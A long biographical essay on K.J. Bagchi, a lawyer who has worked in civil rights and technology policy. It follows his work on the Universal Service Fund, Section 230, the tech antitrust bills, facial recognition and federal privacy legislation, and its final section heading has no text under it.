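# K.J. Bagchi: civil-rights lawyer and technology policy advocate

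## Education, work for elected officials, and counsel at Asian Americans Advancing Justice

Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi is an American lawyer who works on technology policy, which covers who gets internet access, what companies may do with personal data, and how online platforms treat their users. He began his career as a staffer for legislators and political campaigns. He then worked for Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, a national civil-rights organisation based in Washington, D.C.; the Open Technology Institute, the technology policy programme of the think tank New America; and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry policy group with corporate partners. In November 2023 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition with over 240 member groups, announced him as vice president of its Center for Civil Rights and Technology, a title that Alejandra Montoya-Boyer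 held by 2026.

Those employers do not all want the same things from technology regulation, so the career is worth following as a way to compare what one lawyer argued in different jobs. The evidence is thin, though, and comes mostly from short biographies by employers and event organisers that repeat one another.

### What a policy counsel does

A policy counsel is a lawyer who works on legislation and regulation, mostly through comments, letters, testimony and meetings rather than in court. In telecommunications, the main audience is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadband and broadcasting services. When the FCC wants to change a rule, it publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking, which describes its plan and asks questions about it. Anyone can file comments by a first deadline and reply comments, which respond to what others filed, by a second.

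Advocates can also meet commissioners and their staff, but must then file an "ex parte" disclosure describing the conversation. Law360's *Top 3 Groups Lobbying The FCC* counted 205 such filings in one four-week period, with CTIA, the mobile industry's trade group, in first place. Civil-rights groups often attend these meetings together. One disclosure from the Open Technology Institute (2025) records a joint meeting with Commissioner Anna Gomez about broadband labels, attended by its own staff and people from the Leadership Conference, a trade union and several other organisations.

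Coalition letters are based on the same idea, that an agency finds many signatures harder to ignore than one. A policy counsel also writes to committees in Congress, briefs congressional staff and helps with letters that members send to the agency under their own names.

### Education and early posts

Bagchi grew up in Reno, Nevada. According to New America, he earned a bachelor of science in biopsychology at the University of California, Davis, and a law degree at Seattle University School of Law. SXSW's *Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi*, a 2019 speaker biography from the festival in Austin, Texas, lists him as admitted to practice in Maryland. None of his biographies lists a year for either degree or the bar admission.

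He advised members of the Washington State Senate. He also served as legislative counsel to a D.C. councilmember, whom no biography names, and to Mike Honda, a Democratic congressman from California who sat on the House Appropriations Committee. A legislative counsel in such an office is normally a qualified lawyer. A D.C. Council (2024) advertisement for a similar post required a law degree and good standing with a state bar.

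According to SXSW, he drafted legislation on juvenile justice, immigration and consumer protection across these jobs. Immigration is mostly a federal matter, so he may have drafted the immigration legislation for Honda, but this is a guess. Without a bill number or a date, nobody can check which drafts were introduced or passed.

He also did party and campaign work. According to *Koustubh “K.J.” Bagchi*, a biography from the League of United Latin American Citizens for one of its 2021 events, he led outreach to small businesses and to Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders (AAPIs) at the Democratic National Committee. He held fundraising posts at Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and at the AAPI Victory Fund, a political committee.

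The order of these jobs is only partly clear. LULAC places all three political posts before his work in civil society, and therefore before AAJC. According to the same biography, he had lived in Washington, D.C., for almost a decade by 2021, which would put his arrival around 2012 and suggests that the Washington State work came first. It is unclear how the campaign jobs fit around his work for the D.C. Council and in Honda's office.

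The biographies can't be treated as independent sources. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that hosted him at an event, described him in nearly the same sentences as LULAC, and SXSW notes that participants write its programme descriptions themselves. This is usual for speaker biographies and no reason to doubt them, but several pages that give the same job title may all rely on one person's account.

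### Reviving a technology programme

AAJC is the first employer for which there is a document with Bagchi's name on it and an argument inside.

The group was involved in communications policy before Bagchi arrived. In 2009, when it was called the Asian American Justice Center, Northwest Asian Weekly's *New faces in new places* reported that its president, Karen Narasaki, had joined an FCC advisory committee on diversity in communications. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Koustubh “K.J.” Bagchi* says he "led the re-establishment" of AAJC's technology, telecommunications and media programme, which implies that the earlier work had lapsed or at least thinned out. Some work did continue. Advancing Justice | AAJC's *Telecommunications and Technology* page includes two press releases from late 2017 in which John Yang, then AAJC's president and executive director, objected to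 the FCC's repeal of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike.

Yang explained the programme in *Breaking Down Barriers*, an interview with Asian American Policy Review. The interviewer asked what had brought about a "resurgence" in AAJC's telecommunications work. Yang said people usually wonder why a civil-rights group would work on something so technical. He answered that housing, employment and banking have long been civil-rights matters, and that people now find homes, jobs and loans online. A group that cannot get online, or is left out by an advertising algorithm, loses out on all three.

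Yang's other reason was that companies and policymakers tend to assume Asian Americans are already good with technology. He granted that some are early adopters, but compared the community to a barbell, with many people doing well on income and education at one end and many others, particularly Southeast Asians, far behind at the other. Averages hide the second group. He added that technology companies employed many Asian American engineers, but their products still did not suit Asian American users.

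This explains well why the work matters but barely explains why AAJC resumed it when it did. Yang also listed technology below immigration, the census, voting rights and discrimination among his priorities, and he did not mention Bagchi. The source for the claim that Bagchi led the revival is therefore the Leadership Conference, a later employer.

The revived programme mostly submitted comments and letters to federal agencies and Congress. In November 2018, AAJC and four allied groups sent privacy comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications. Advancing Justice | AAJC's *Asian Americans Advancing Justice* (2019) announced similar comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2019, and Advancing Justice | AAJC's *Letters to Congress on Digital Privacy* (2019) went to House and Senate committees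 in April. By January 2020, the group had collected these, with blog posts and a backgrounder, on a public resource page, Advancing Justice | AAJC's *Privacy* (2020).

In the 2018 comments, Advancing Justice | AAJC (2018) and its allies wanted companies to write privacy notices in plain language and make them readable by translation software. About a third of Asian Americans have limited English, so a policy that only a fluent reader can follow gives them no real chance to consent. The groups asked for a ban on harmful uses of data, citing criticism of Facebook for letting advertisers hide housing ads from Black, Latino and Asian American users. They also wanted the FTC to be able to write rules and impose civil penalties, with state attorneys general enforcing privacy law alongside it.

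Only the organisations signed these comments. New America lists consumer privacy as part of Bagchi's major work at AAJC, so he may well have contributed to the comments, but his start date there is not public and nothing links him to the text.

### The Universal Service Fund cap

A filing of 26 August 2019 directs questions to Bagchi as AAJC's "Senior Counsel for Telecommunications, Technology, and Media". Filipina Women's Network, one of the three organisations that signed it, posted it in full as *Federal Universal Service Fund is Integral to AAPI Communities* (2019). Because the signatories are organisations, the filing doesn't establish that Bagchi wrote it, but the contact on a legal filing is usually the lawyer responsible for it. SXSW listed him as senior staff attorney the same year, New America and the Leadership Conference later called him senior counsel, and LULAC and Public Knowledge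 called him AAJC's tech policy attorney.

The subject was digital inclusion, meaning policies to give everyone affordable internet access and the devices and skills to use it. The federal government pays for much of this through the Universal Service Fund. The fund's four programmes support rural networks, schools and libraries, rural health care, and, through Lifeline, phone and broadband subsidies for low-income households. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund based on their interstate and international revenues and pass the cost on to customers.

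Each programme already had its own cap or budget. The FCC's *Universal Service Contribution Methodology* (2019) proposed a single cap over all four and suggested $11.42 billion a year, the sum of their 2018 budgets. The FCC asked how it should reduce spending if forecasts exceeded the cap, whether by ranking the programmes against each other, perhaps by cost-effectiveness, or by cutting them all by the same amount.

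Lifeline had a budget of $2.25 billion, adjusted for inflation, but payments did not automatically stop when the program exceeded it. An overall cap with automatic cuts could therefore limit Lifeline's spending in a way that its own budget did not.

In a reply comment, AAJC, the Filipina Women's Network and the Japanese American Citizens League asked the FCC to reject the cap. They agreed with an earlier filing by Public Knowledge and the National Hispanic Media Coalition, which had argued that a cap would make the programmes compete for money and would most harm Black, Hispanic and Native American households. AAJC and its partners extended the argument to people it had left out.

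They had an awkward fact to deal with, which is that surveys tend to show Asian Americans as very well connected. Pew Research Center's *English-speaking Asian Americans stand out for their technology use* is a well-known example, and Pew put internet use in that group at 97 percent in 2014. The three groups replied that most such surveys reach only proficient English speakers, often online, and then lump together people with origins in more than 20 countries. (Pew's own title concedes the first point.) In place of the averages they offered figures for separate communities:

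| Indicator | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a high-school diploma | Japanese Americans, 4.5% | Burmese Americans, 47% |
| In poverty | Filipino Americans, 6.6% | Burmese Americans, 29.3% |
| Limited English proficiency | Indian Americans, 19.7% | Vietnamese Americans, 50.2% |
| Enrolled in food assistance (SNAP) | Thai Americans, 2.38% | Bhutanese Americans, 67.3% |

SNAP is in the table because enrolment in it can qualify a household for Lifeline.

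The spread is enormous, which undercuts the idea of a uniformly well-connected community. But these numbers measure things that tend to go with a lack of internet access, not access itself, and the groups wrote only that the figures let them "project a potential lack of digital access". They did not estimate how many Asian American households used Lifeline or would lose it, perhaps because the data did not exist. OCA, another Asian American advocacy group, also lacked data when potential supporters asked it for numbers, according to Community Networks' *OCA-Asian Pacific American Advocates Challenges ‘Model Minority’ Myth to Close Digital Access*. AAJC has since commissioned or run phone polling in Asian languages, and Advancing Justice | AAJC's *Digital Equity* page now has a direct figure of 17 percent without reliable high-speed internet at home.

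FCC chairman Ajit Pai (2019) told worried members of Congress, in replies to their letters dated 21 August, that a cap would limit what consumers pay into the Universal Service Fund and that the proposed level was more than $3 billion above current spending. Commissioner Michael O'Rielly, who had pushed for a cap for years, denied that it was a back-door cap on Lifeline, though he said he would willingly vote for an explicit one. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Does the Universal Service Fund Need a Cap?* (2019) reports both remarks and the dissent of the two Democratic commissioners, who warned of a "universal service hunger games".

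Whether the $3 billion of headroom was reassuring depends on how many households Lifeline is meant to reach. AAJC and its partners pointed out that only 28 percent of eligible households took part in 2017, and that subscribers had since fallen from about 10.7 million to just over 9 million. If that is the natural level of demand, the cap would not affect Lifeline for years. If the aim is to reach the other 72 percent, full participation at the 2017 cost per household would raise spending from about $1.26 billion to roughly $4.5 billion, and that increase alone would use up about all of Pai's margin. The three groups did not make this calculation, which would have strengthened their case. They argued only that eligible families would be shut out "once the cap is met".

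They also did not answer Pai's point about consumers' bills, which a full reply would have addressed. The charge that supports the fund was around 20 percent of the revenues it applies to, and poor households that pay for phone service pay it too.

Advancing Justice | AAJC (2019) reported that, at the same time, it had collaborated with an unnamed congressional office on a letter to Pai. Speed Matters' *Fourteen members of Congress urge FCC not to cap the Universal Service* (2019) reported that more than 60 organisations, including the Leadership Conference, opposed the cap.

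In correspondence from the FCC (2019), Pai still described the cap as a proposal on 2 December, six months after the agency released it. Even if opposition slowed the proposal, there is no way to separate the effect of AAJC's filing from the effect of similar requests by dozens of other groups.

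## From a public-interest institute to a technology industry group

In late August 2019, AAJC's filing on the Universal Service Fund still listed Bagchi as its contact. By June 2020 he had moved to the Open Technology Institute (OTI) and co-written an OTI report on how internet platforms were dealing with false claims about COVID-19. He was senior policy counsel at OTI. New America lists his subjects as privacy and platform accountability, the latter meaning rules and pressure that make online services answer for how they moderate, rank and target content.

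### OTI and the fight over Section 230

The Open Technology Institute (OTI) combines policy advocacy with technical work. *OTI at 15*, its anniversary report, lists universal access among the institute's principles and calls privacy and freedom of expression "fundamental human rights". OTI's parent, New America, is a nonprofit that relies on grants and donations. Most of its backers are not technology companies, but Google has funded it, so the funding of Bagchi's two employers differs only in how much comes from technology companies.

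In the summer of 2020, much of the debate in Washington about online platforms concerned Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 shields online services from most liability for what their users post and also protects them when they choose to take posts down. A newspaper can face a libel suit over a reader's letter it prints, but a social network usually can't face one over a user's post.

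President Trump signed an executive order against this protection in May 2020, after Twitter attached a fact check to his posts. In *OTI Condemns Executive Order That Would Promote, Not Prevent Censorship*, Sharon Bradford Franklin, policy director of the Open Technology Institute (OTI), called the order an unconstitutional attempt to intimidate platforms. Several members of Congress had their own bills, and OTI thought most of these bills would gut the law's protections for speech.

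It was more favourable to the Platform Accountability and Consumer Transparency (PACT) Act, from Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican. The bill would have required platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation and to take complaints, including through a call centre with live staff. Platforms would have had 24 hours to remove a post after receiving a court order finding it illegal, and 14 days to deal with a complaint that said only that a post broke their own rules. Small companies got an exception. Platforms would also have lost Section 230 as a defence whenever the federal government enforced a civil law against them.

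### What Bagchi signed

On 28 July 2020, the Open Technology Institute (2020) sent a statement on the bill to the Senate subcommittee holding a hearing on it. Bagchi signed the statement with Spandana Singh, a policy analyst. It is the most detailed argument he signed in either job.

Singh and Bagchi supported the reporting requirements and wanted them to go further. They thought platforms should have to disclose how many posts and accounts were flagged by government referral units and by "trusted flaggers" (outside parties whose complaints get special handling). They also wanted platforms to count removals separately from milder measures, such as labelling a post or showing it to fewer people, because the public knew very little about how platforms used these milder measures.

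They objected mainly to the deadlines. A platform that risks liability for leaving a post up, but risks little for taking it down, will take it down when in doubt. They pointed to Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which also had a 24-hour limit, and argued that such laws push companies towards broad censorship.

They then noted that the bill did not specify whether court orders included default judgments, which a court may issue when the defendant never shows up. Online, the person who wrote a post may be anonymous and may not know about the case, so someone who merely disliked the post could sue, win by default and send the order to the platform. The bill also did not address orders under appeal, or whether a platform had to restore a post if a higher court found it legal.

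They found a similar gap in the appeals process. A platform did not have to notify a user it had failed to reach after "reasonable steps", which the bill never defined, so people could lose the chance to appeal.

On privacy, they objected that the bill set no limits on what user data call-centre staff could see, or on how long the company could keep what callers told it.

Singh and Bagchi's last objection was to federal enforcement. They asked which civil laws had gone unenforced because of Section 230, and warned that platforms could end up subject to "the political whims of appointed agency heads", a plausible concern two months after the executive order.

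The German comparison is the weakest part of the statement. Under the German law, companies had to judge whether a post was obviously illegal. Under the PACT Act, a court would already have ruled, so a platform would have much less to guess about. The points about default judgments and appeals are better because they show how a court order could still be a bad guide. But better drafting, which Singh and Bagchi were asking for, could fix those problems.

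OTI faced the harder question of what would make platforms protect people if liability didn't. Consumer Reports also opposed Trump's order, but its director of consumer privacy and technology policy, Justin Brookman, said that Section 230 immunity left platforms "without enough reason to act to protect their users". OTI's answer was transparency, notice and appeals. These measures help a user whose post a platform wrongly removed, but they do much less for someone whose harasser's post stays up, unless they embarrass the company into doing better.

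This disagreement remains unresolved. Critics at a Senate hearing on 30 years of Section 230, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, included the former congressman Brad Carson, who had argued that the law let companies "escape accountability". Daphne Keller of Stanford, a former Google lawyer, said the law was "not sacrosanct" but that she had not yet seen a better option.

### Dating the move to the Chamber of Progress

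Bagchi was at the Chamber of Progress by 16 December 2021, when LULAC listed him as the Chamber's senior director of federal public policy for a panel on free speech and Section 230. The Chamber announced in June 2021 that it was expanding its team with "Democratic policy veterans", but the headline doesn't name him, so he could have started at any time between the PACT Act statement and the panel. *Koustubh Bagchi*, an undated biography from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, gives his later title as vice president of technology policy. The Leadership Conference describes that job in the past tense and announced his next one in November 2023.

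A 2025 American Bazaar article about a podcast says he joined the Chamber in "early 2025". That date is wrong by more than three years and conflicts with the article's opening, which introduces him as vice president of the Leadership Conference's Center. The article also credits him with a "pivotal role" in drafting net neutrality legislation while at OTI. New America's biography doesn't mention this, and an article with such a basic mistake is not enough to establish it.

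### What the Chamber wanted

The Chamber of Progress started in 2021, describes itself as centre-left and gets its funding from its corporate partners. Alain Xiong-Calmes named Snap and Google as examples of these partners when he testified for the group before Virginia legislators (*Testimony of Alain Xiong-Calmes*, 2024).

Chamber of Progress had much wider interests than OTI. Its *Other Resources*, a dated list of its letters and filings, shows that it supported self-driving cars and opposed caps on food delivery fees. During Bagchi's time there, its main fights in Congress were over Section 230 and a set of competition bills.

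The Chamber's public statements on these bills quote other people or appear under their names, mostly that of its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich. Bagchi's first title there suggests that the federal bills were part of his job. But the arguments below are the Chamber's, and there is no evidence of which ones he wrote or would have made himself.

### The competition bills

In June 2021, members of the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust panel proposed a package of bills aimed at the largest platforms. Two Senate bills followed. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have barred dominant platforms from self-preferencing, or favouring their own products over those of rivals who depend on the platform. The Open App Markets Act would have applied a similar rule to large app stores and required them to accept other payment systems and let users install apps from elsewhere.

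Kovacevich first argued against the House package on grounds of convenience. In a Chamber of Progress statement, he accepted data portability rules, which let users take their data to another service, and more money for antitrust enforcers. But he said the bills would ban things people like, such as Amazon's own-brand batteries or Google Maps appearing in Google's search results.

That was a stretch for the Senate bill, because a company barred from favouring its own batteries could still sell them. The Chamber's own November 2021 fact sheet on the bill claimed only that it would "reduce access" to Amazon's house brand.

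His second argument was that the bills could make it harder for platforms to remove hate speech and disinformation. The clearest explanation of how a competition bill could do this comes from outside the Chamber. In February 2022, eight organisations and two academics, one of them Keller, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee about the app store bill. Their letter, TechFreedom's *Committee Markup of S.2710, the Open App Markets Act* (2022), works through an example.

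Google had removed Parler, a social network popular on the right, from its app store after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The bill barred a store from "unreasonably preferencing" its own apps or those of business partners. Parler could argue that Google had favoured YouTube, which it owns, or Facebook, a partner, by leaving them up while they carried similar posts. Google would reply that it was enforcing its content rules. But the bill defined unreasonable preferencing only as something that "includes" ranking apps by who owns them, so a court might decide that the term covered other conduct too.

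Even if Parler lost, a store that expected a lawsuit every time it removed an app would remove fewer, because cases that depend on facts are slow and expensive. TechFreedom and the other signatories feared this effect. They also quoted at least one senator who hoped for it, Ted Cruz, who had told colleagues that the self-preferencing bill would bring some improvement on "the problem of censorship".

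They proposed rewriting the ban to cover only preferences based on ownership. This would have dealt with most of the moderation problem and kept the rule against self-preferencing. It would not have satisfied the Chamber, because its complaint about lost conveniences was about that rule.

Supporters of the bills had a substantial case. According to the Department of Commerce, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had received comments from the Chamber in May 2022, later concluded that Apple and Google act as gatekeepers over apps and that their policies could inflate prices and reduce innovation. The *AICOA coalition letter*, which backs a later version of the self-preferencing bill, argues that small businesses depend on the big platforms to reach customers, and that both the businesses and their customers pay when the platforms charge too much.

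Opposing the bills was also not the obvious position for a centre-left group. The Center for American Progress, a think tank about as close to the Democratic Party as any in Washington, welcomed the committee votes for both bills in *CAP's Erin Simpson Praises Senate Judiciary Committee Bipartisan Action on Tech Antitrust*. The self-preferencing bill passed the committee by 16 votes to 6. Late in 2022 senators tried to pass the app store bill without a recorded vote, and the Chamber of Progress criticised the attempt. Neither bill became law in that Congress.

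### How far the positions moved

The two employers wanted much the same result on Section 230. In October 2021, four House Democrats proposed letting people sue platforms for using personal data to recommend some harmful posts. The Chamber of Progress replied that the bill would lead to more harmful viral content. Before a House hearing that December, the group asked Congress to first study the effects of SESTA/FOSTA, a 2018 law that removed Section 230's protection for some content related to sex trafficking. The request was reasonable and resembled OTI's demand that the PACT Act's sponsors say which problem they were solving.

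The Chamber later defended the law in the Supreme Court. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, relatives of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Chamber of Progress' *Amicus brief* announces a joint filing by seven organisations, which argued that choosing what to show is an editorial function and that platforms can't moderate well without algorithms. The Court ruled in 2023 without deciding what Section 230 covers.

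The reasons differed, though. Singh and Bagchi worried that legal risk would make platforms remove too much, while the Chamber mostly worried that it would make them remove too little. Legal risk can have either effect, depending on whether the person suing wants a post removed or restored. Section 230 blocks many suits of both kinds, so a free-expression group and an industry group can both defend it.

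OTI and the Chamber disagreed about transparency. OTI wanted a law to force platforms to report on their moderation, and that was the part of the PACT Act it liked best. In July 2021 the Chamber wrote to California legislators against A.B. 587, a bill to make large social media companies disclose their content policies and report on how they enforced them. The Chamber said in the letter's title that the bill "Tips Off Criminals and Bad Actors". OTI had asked for more detail of this kind, and it is hard to see how one person could hold both positions without some explanation. But Bagchi can't be assumed to have changed his mind, because this was a state bill, his first known title at the Chamber covered federal policy, and he may not have joined yet.

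Privacy is less clear-cut. The Chamber of Progress supported a federal privacy law, on the condition that "the ad-supported Internet remains accessible to all". According to a list of its statements, it also welcomed a House proposal to spend $1 billion on a new privacy and security bureau at the FTC. AAJC had also wanted a stronger FTC. But the condition about advertising could matter a lot, because strict limits on data collection also limit targeted ads, which pay for much of what Google and Snap do. The Chamber also opposed state bills in California and Arizona to restrict the use of biometric data, such as face scans.

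### Industry money and independence

Critics of groups like the Chamber say that they make company lobbying look like something broader. Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), which concerns a children's online safety bill, describes TechNet, a network of technology executives, under the heading "Big Tech proxies and astroturf groups", where "astroturf" means fake grassroots. Any advocacy group with corporate backers has to answer the same charge.

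The Chamber responds, in a statement attached to its press releases, that its partners have no vote on or veto over its positions, and that it keeps to its principles "even when our partners disagree". It supports some policies that companies would be unlikely to propose themselves, including higher corporate taxes to pay for a bigger social safety net. It is also open about being an industry group, so "astroturf" does not describe it well.

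Still, a partner without a vote can stop paying, and the Chamber knows this when it decides what to say. A better test would be whether it has fought for a bill that would have cost its main funders money. It had that chance with the competition bills and took the side that suited Google. That doesn't make its arguments wrong, and groups with quite different interests supported the one about moderation. OTI faces a milder version of the same question over New America's donors, though its PACT Act statement asked for reporting duties that would also have applied to Google.

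## Leading the Center for Civil Rights and Technology

In November 2023 Bagchi returned to civil-rights work by joining the Leadership Conference, a coalition founded in 1950. Its board includes the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union, the labour federation AFL-CIO and his former employer AAJC. By its own account, it has coordinated national lobbying for every major civil-rights law since 1957. A sister organisation, the Leadership Conference Education Fund, does research and public education.

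### A hub for the coalition

The two organisations launched the Center together in September 2023. The coalition had already published civil-rights principles for "big data" in 2014 and had spoken out against facial recognition since 2016. But in *Centering Tech and AI on Civil Rights*, a Leadership Conference podcast episode taped in January 2024, Bagchi explained that many of the coalition's members had no staff to work on technology. He said that Maya Wiley, the coalition's president, wanted one unit that could work with the members and with colleagues working on housing, health care and criminal justice. The Center would lobby, educate the members and do research, which he admitted the coalition had done little of before.

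Its work fell into three areas. The first, AI and privacy, covered what companies do with personal data and what automated systems decide based on it. The second, voting and platform accountability, dealt largely with false information about elections. The third, broadband access, continued the kind of work Bagchi had done at AAJC and included support for the Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal subsidy for household internet bills. The Center has since renamed the second area "industry accountability", according to its current web page, The Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology*.

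On 6 November 2023, the Leadership Conference announced several senior appointments, including Bagchi's. It listed his vice presidency at the Chamber of Progress before his public-interest and legislative jobs, and did not mention that the Chamber was an industry group.

Bagchi was more direct on the podcast. He told the host that industry associations always say they just want to know the rules, but that he knew from working at one that they also want "less burden" in complying. This is the closest thing on record to a comment on his old job. He didn't say which of the Chamber's positions he had disagreed with, if any.

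The Center held its first big event in Washington on 13 February 2024. The Leadership Conference's programme, *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Convening* (2024), lists a five-minute welcome by Bagchi. The keynote speakers were Representative Yvette Clarke, Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) chair Charlotte Burrows, and Alvaro Bedoya of the FTC. Mozilla was the only technology company with a speaker. In April, Axios reported that the Center was setting up an advisory council of academics and civil-society leaders, including John Yang of AAJC and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. None of the members Axios named worked for a technology company.

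David Toomey, a fellow at the Center, did much of the election work. On the podcast, he described pressing platforms to apply their own rules against false voting information, especially to prominent users. That same week, New Hampshire voters had received robocalls imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote in the primary.

This emphasis differed from that of OTI, where Bagchi had warned about platforms removing too much. The two positions can be compatible, since OTI was worried about legal penalties and Toomey was asking companies to follow their own rules. But public pressure can also make a platform remove too much, which nobody on the podcast mentioned.

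### Facial recognition and the privacy bill

Bagchi issued three substantial documents under his own name in 2024. The first was written testimony for a federal body that investigates discrimination. *Testimony of K.J. Bagchi Before the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights* (Bagchi, 2024) described seven people arrested after facial recognition software misidentified them. Detroit police held one of them, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours when she was eight months pregnant. Another, Alonzo Sawyer, spent nine days in jail in Maryland for an assault committed by a man seven inches shorter and 20 years younger. Bagchi also cited a Government Accountability Office finding that the Justice and Homeland Security departments had used the technology without requiring staff to be trained in it.

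Bagchi wrote that facial recognition threatens civil rights and that technology that threatens civil rights should be banned, which together amount to a call for a ban on facial recognition. Yet most of his recommendations are for agencies that keep using it. He wrote that they should test systems before deployment, get independent evaluations, train staff, consult affected groups and give people a way to correct mistakes.

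Asking for a ban while preparing for its rejection is a sensible way to lobby, but it leaves open whether the coalition would accept a system that passed every test. It probably would not, because its older objections, which Bagchi repeated, include harms that arise "regardless of technical accuracy". The Chamber had opposed state limits on biometric data, so his two employers held very different positions on this subject.

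The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights later published a report recommending regulations and best practices, and said that federal oversight had lagged behind the use of the technology.

The other two documents concern the American Privacy Rights Act, a bill to set national rules for personal data. In The Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Letter for the Record* (2024), dated 17 April, Bagchi welcomed the draft. He liked its ban on using data to discriminate in the sale of goods and services, its requirement to test algorithms for bias, and its right for individuals to sue. He wanted tighter limits on data brokers and a broader list of protected groups, and worried that the bill would override state privacy laws.

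Then lawmakers cut the civil-rights provisions. The coalition's telecommunications task force protested on 21 June in The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates Decry Removal of Civil Rights Protections in APRA* (2024). Four days later, in The Leadership Conference's *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), the coalition and its allies asked to delay the markup, the session where a committee amends and votes on a bill. The committee cancelled the markup.

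In The Leadership Conference's *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (2024), Bagchi responded that going ahead without the safeguards would have been "an egregious mistake". He asked Congress to restore them and to add protections for sexual orientation and gender identity.

The headline of that press release credits civil-rights leaders with the cancellation. That September, the Center gave a more careful account in The Leadership Conference's *Snapshot* (2024), a briefing on privacy and AI, attributing the cancellation to reported opposition from both advocacy groups and corporations. Bagchi's side may have helped stop a bill it disliked, but it did not get the provisions back.

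*Snapshot* lists Bagchi among six staff who assisted with it. It summarises a closed meeting of advocates on 30 May 2024 and includes a disclaimer that it isn't a shared agenda, so its proposals can't be treated as his. Several groups at the meeting wanted a clear ban on advertising that tracks people across websites, whereas the Chamber, his previous employer, had supported a privacy law only if it protected ad-funded services.

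The organisation issued many other documents while Bagchi was there, including comments to the Justice Department on AI in criminal justice (The Leadership Conference, 2024). In May 2025 the Center released its Innovation Framework, a guide for companies that build, fund or use AI. Frank Torres, an adviser to the Center, explained the framework on a Tech Policy Press podcast, according to Metacast's *Considering a New 'Civil Rights Approach to AI'* (2025). Bagchi ran the Center and presumably had a say in most of this work, but the evidence does not show his specific role.

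### His case on AI

Bagchi has made his general argument about AI in interviews. Besides the January 2024 podcast, he discussed deepfakes, privacy and federal policy on In AI We Trust?'s *Encoding Justice* (2024). In 2025 he appeared on "Regulating AI", hosted by Sanjay Puri. The American Bazaar quoted that interview in the article that misdates his move to the Chamber.

He told Puri that AI had already had a "negative impact" on people's civil rights. The wrongful arrests support this well, although in one of the seven cases the victim of the crime had also picked out the wrong man. On the January podcast he had mentioned automated systems that help decide who gets public benefits and what sentence a defendant receives, but he didn't describe a case. The arrests show that serious harm happens, but not how common it is, in policing or elsewhere.

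Bagchi also said that people often don't know that a system has harmed them, which helps explain why figures are scarce. A job applicant who gets a rejection email at 3 a.m. may suspect that no human read the application, but can't tell whether the software rejected it because of something on the résumé, or what that was. Bagchi had said on the earlier podcast that this makes civil-rights claims hard to bring, because they require proof of harm.

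One objection is that existing law already covers this, and it largely does. *Snapshot* itself cites EEOC guidance that longstanding discrimination law applies to hiring algorithms. It also notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has twice told lenders they must explain a refusal of credit even if an algorithm made the decision.

But a right is hard to enforce without evidence. A person refused a loan can demand reasons, while a rejected job applicant generally can't. Bagchi's example is therefore a good argument for disclosure and testing but a weaker one for new bans, because discriminating against the applicant is already illegal.

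### Measuring disparate impact

Bagchi's conclusion, as he put it to Puri, is that "no system should be used as a basis for a discriminatory result". How strict this standard is depends on what counts as discriminatory.

Kristen Clarke, who headed the Justice Department's civil rights division under President Biden, explained the two legal theories of discrimination in *Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke Delivers Keynote*. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, though an employer can defend the practice by showing a sufficient justification.

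As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and software chooses whom to interview:

| | Applicants | Interviewed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Group B | 400 | 72 | 18% |

Group B's rate is 0.6 times group A's (0.18 / 0.30). Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a rule-of-thumb sign of adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the software would have had to pick 96 people from group B instead of 72.

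In this example of Bagchi's 3 a.m. problem, 120 people from group B would have got interviews at group A's rate, 48 more than did. None of the 328 people rejected from group B can tell whether they would have been among those 48. Only someone with everyone's results, usually the employer or the company that sold the software, can see the pattern.

The ratio is only a first test. If 3 of 10 people in one group got interviews and 2 of 10 in the other, the ratio would be 0.67, but one more interview in the second group would make the rates equal. Even a large, reliable difference doesn't decide the case. If the software marked people down for gaps in their employment, the employer could argue that this was related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants could still win by showing that the employer refused to use another method that would work as well with less disparity.

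Critics say this is the wrong standard altogether. Groups can differ in experience or qualifications for reasons the employer didn't cause. An employer who fears a lawsuit over the totals may also start choosing people by race or sex to make them look right, which would wrong the individuals who lose out.

The usual reply is that the justification defence protects an employer whose test really measures ability. Results also matter when software makes the choice, because a program has no intentions to prove. It can disadvantage a group without receiving data on race, by relying on something correlated with race, such as a postcode.

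I doubt that this fully answers the critics, and a case involving Meta shows why. *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey of 75 bills on AI discrimination, describes how Meta agreed to add a second algorithm to its advertising system. The algorithm adjusted who saw an ad until the audience was more representative of the people eligible to see it. Critics can accurately call that balancing by group, even if supporters can also accurately call it a practical fix for a biased system.

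Advocates also don't always ask for the legal test, which includes a defence for justified practices. In one item, *Snapshot* calls for "explicitly prohibiting" AI tools with a disparate impact on protected groups, without mentioning this defence. Taken literally, this would outlaw many useful tests. In his testimony, Bagchi more mildly asked agencies to "consider" disparate impact. His line to Puri could mean either, and the published excerpts don't show which he meant.

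### The cost of compliance

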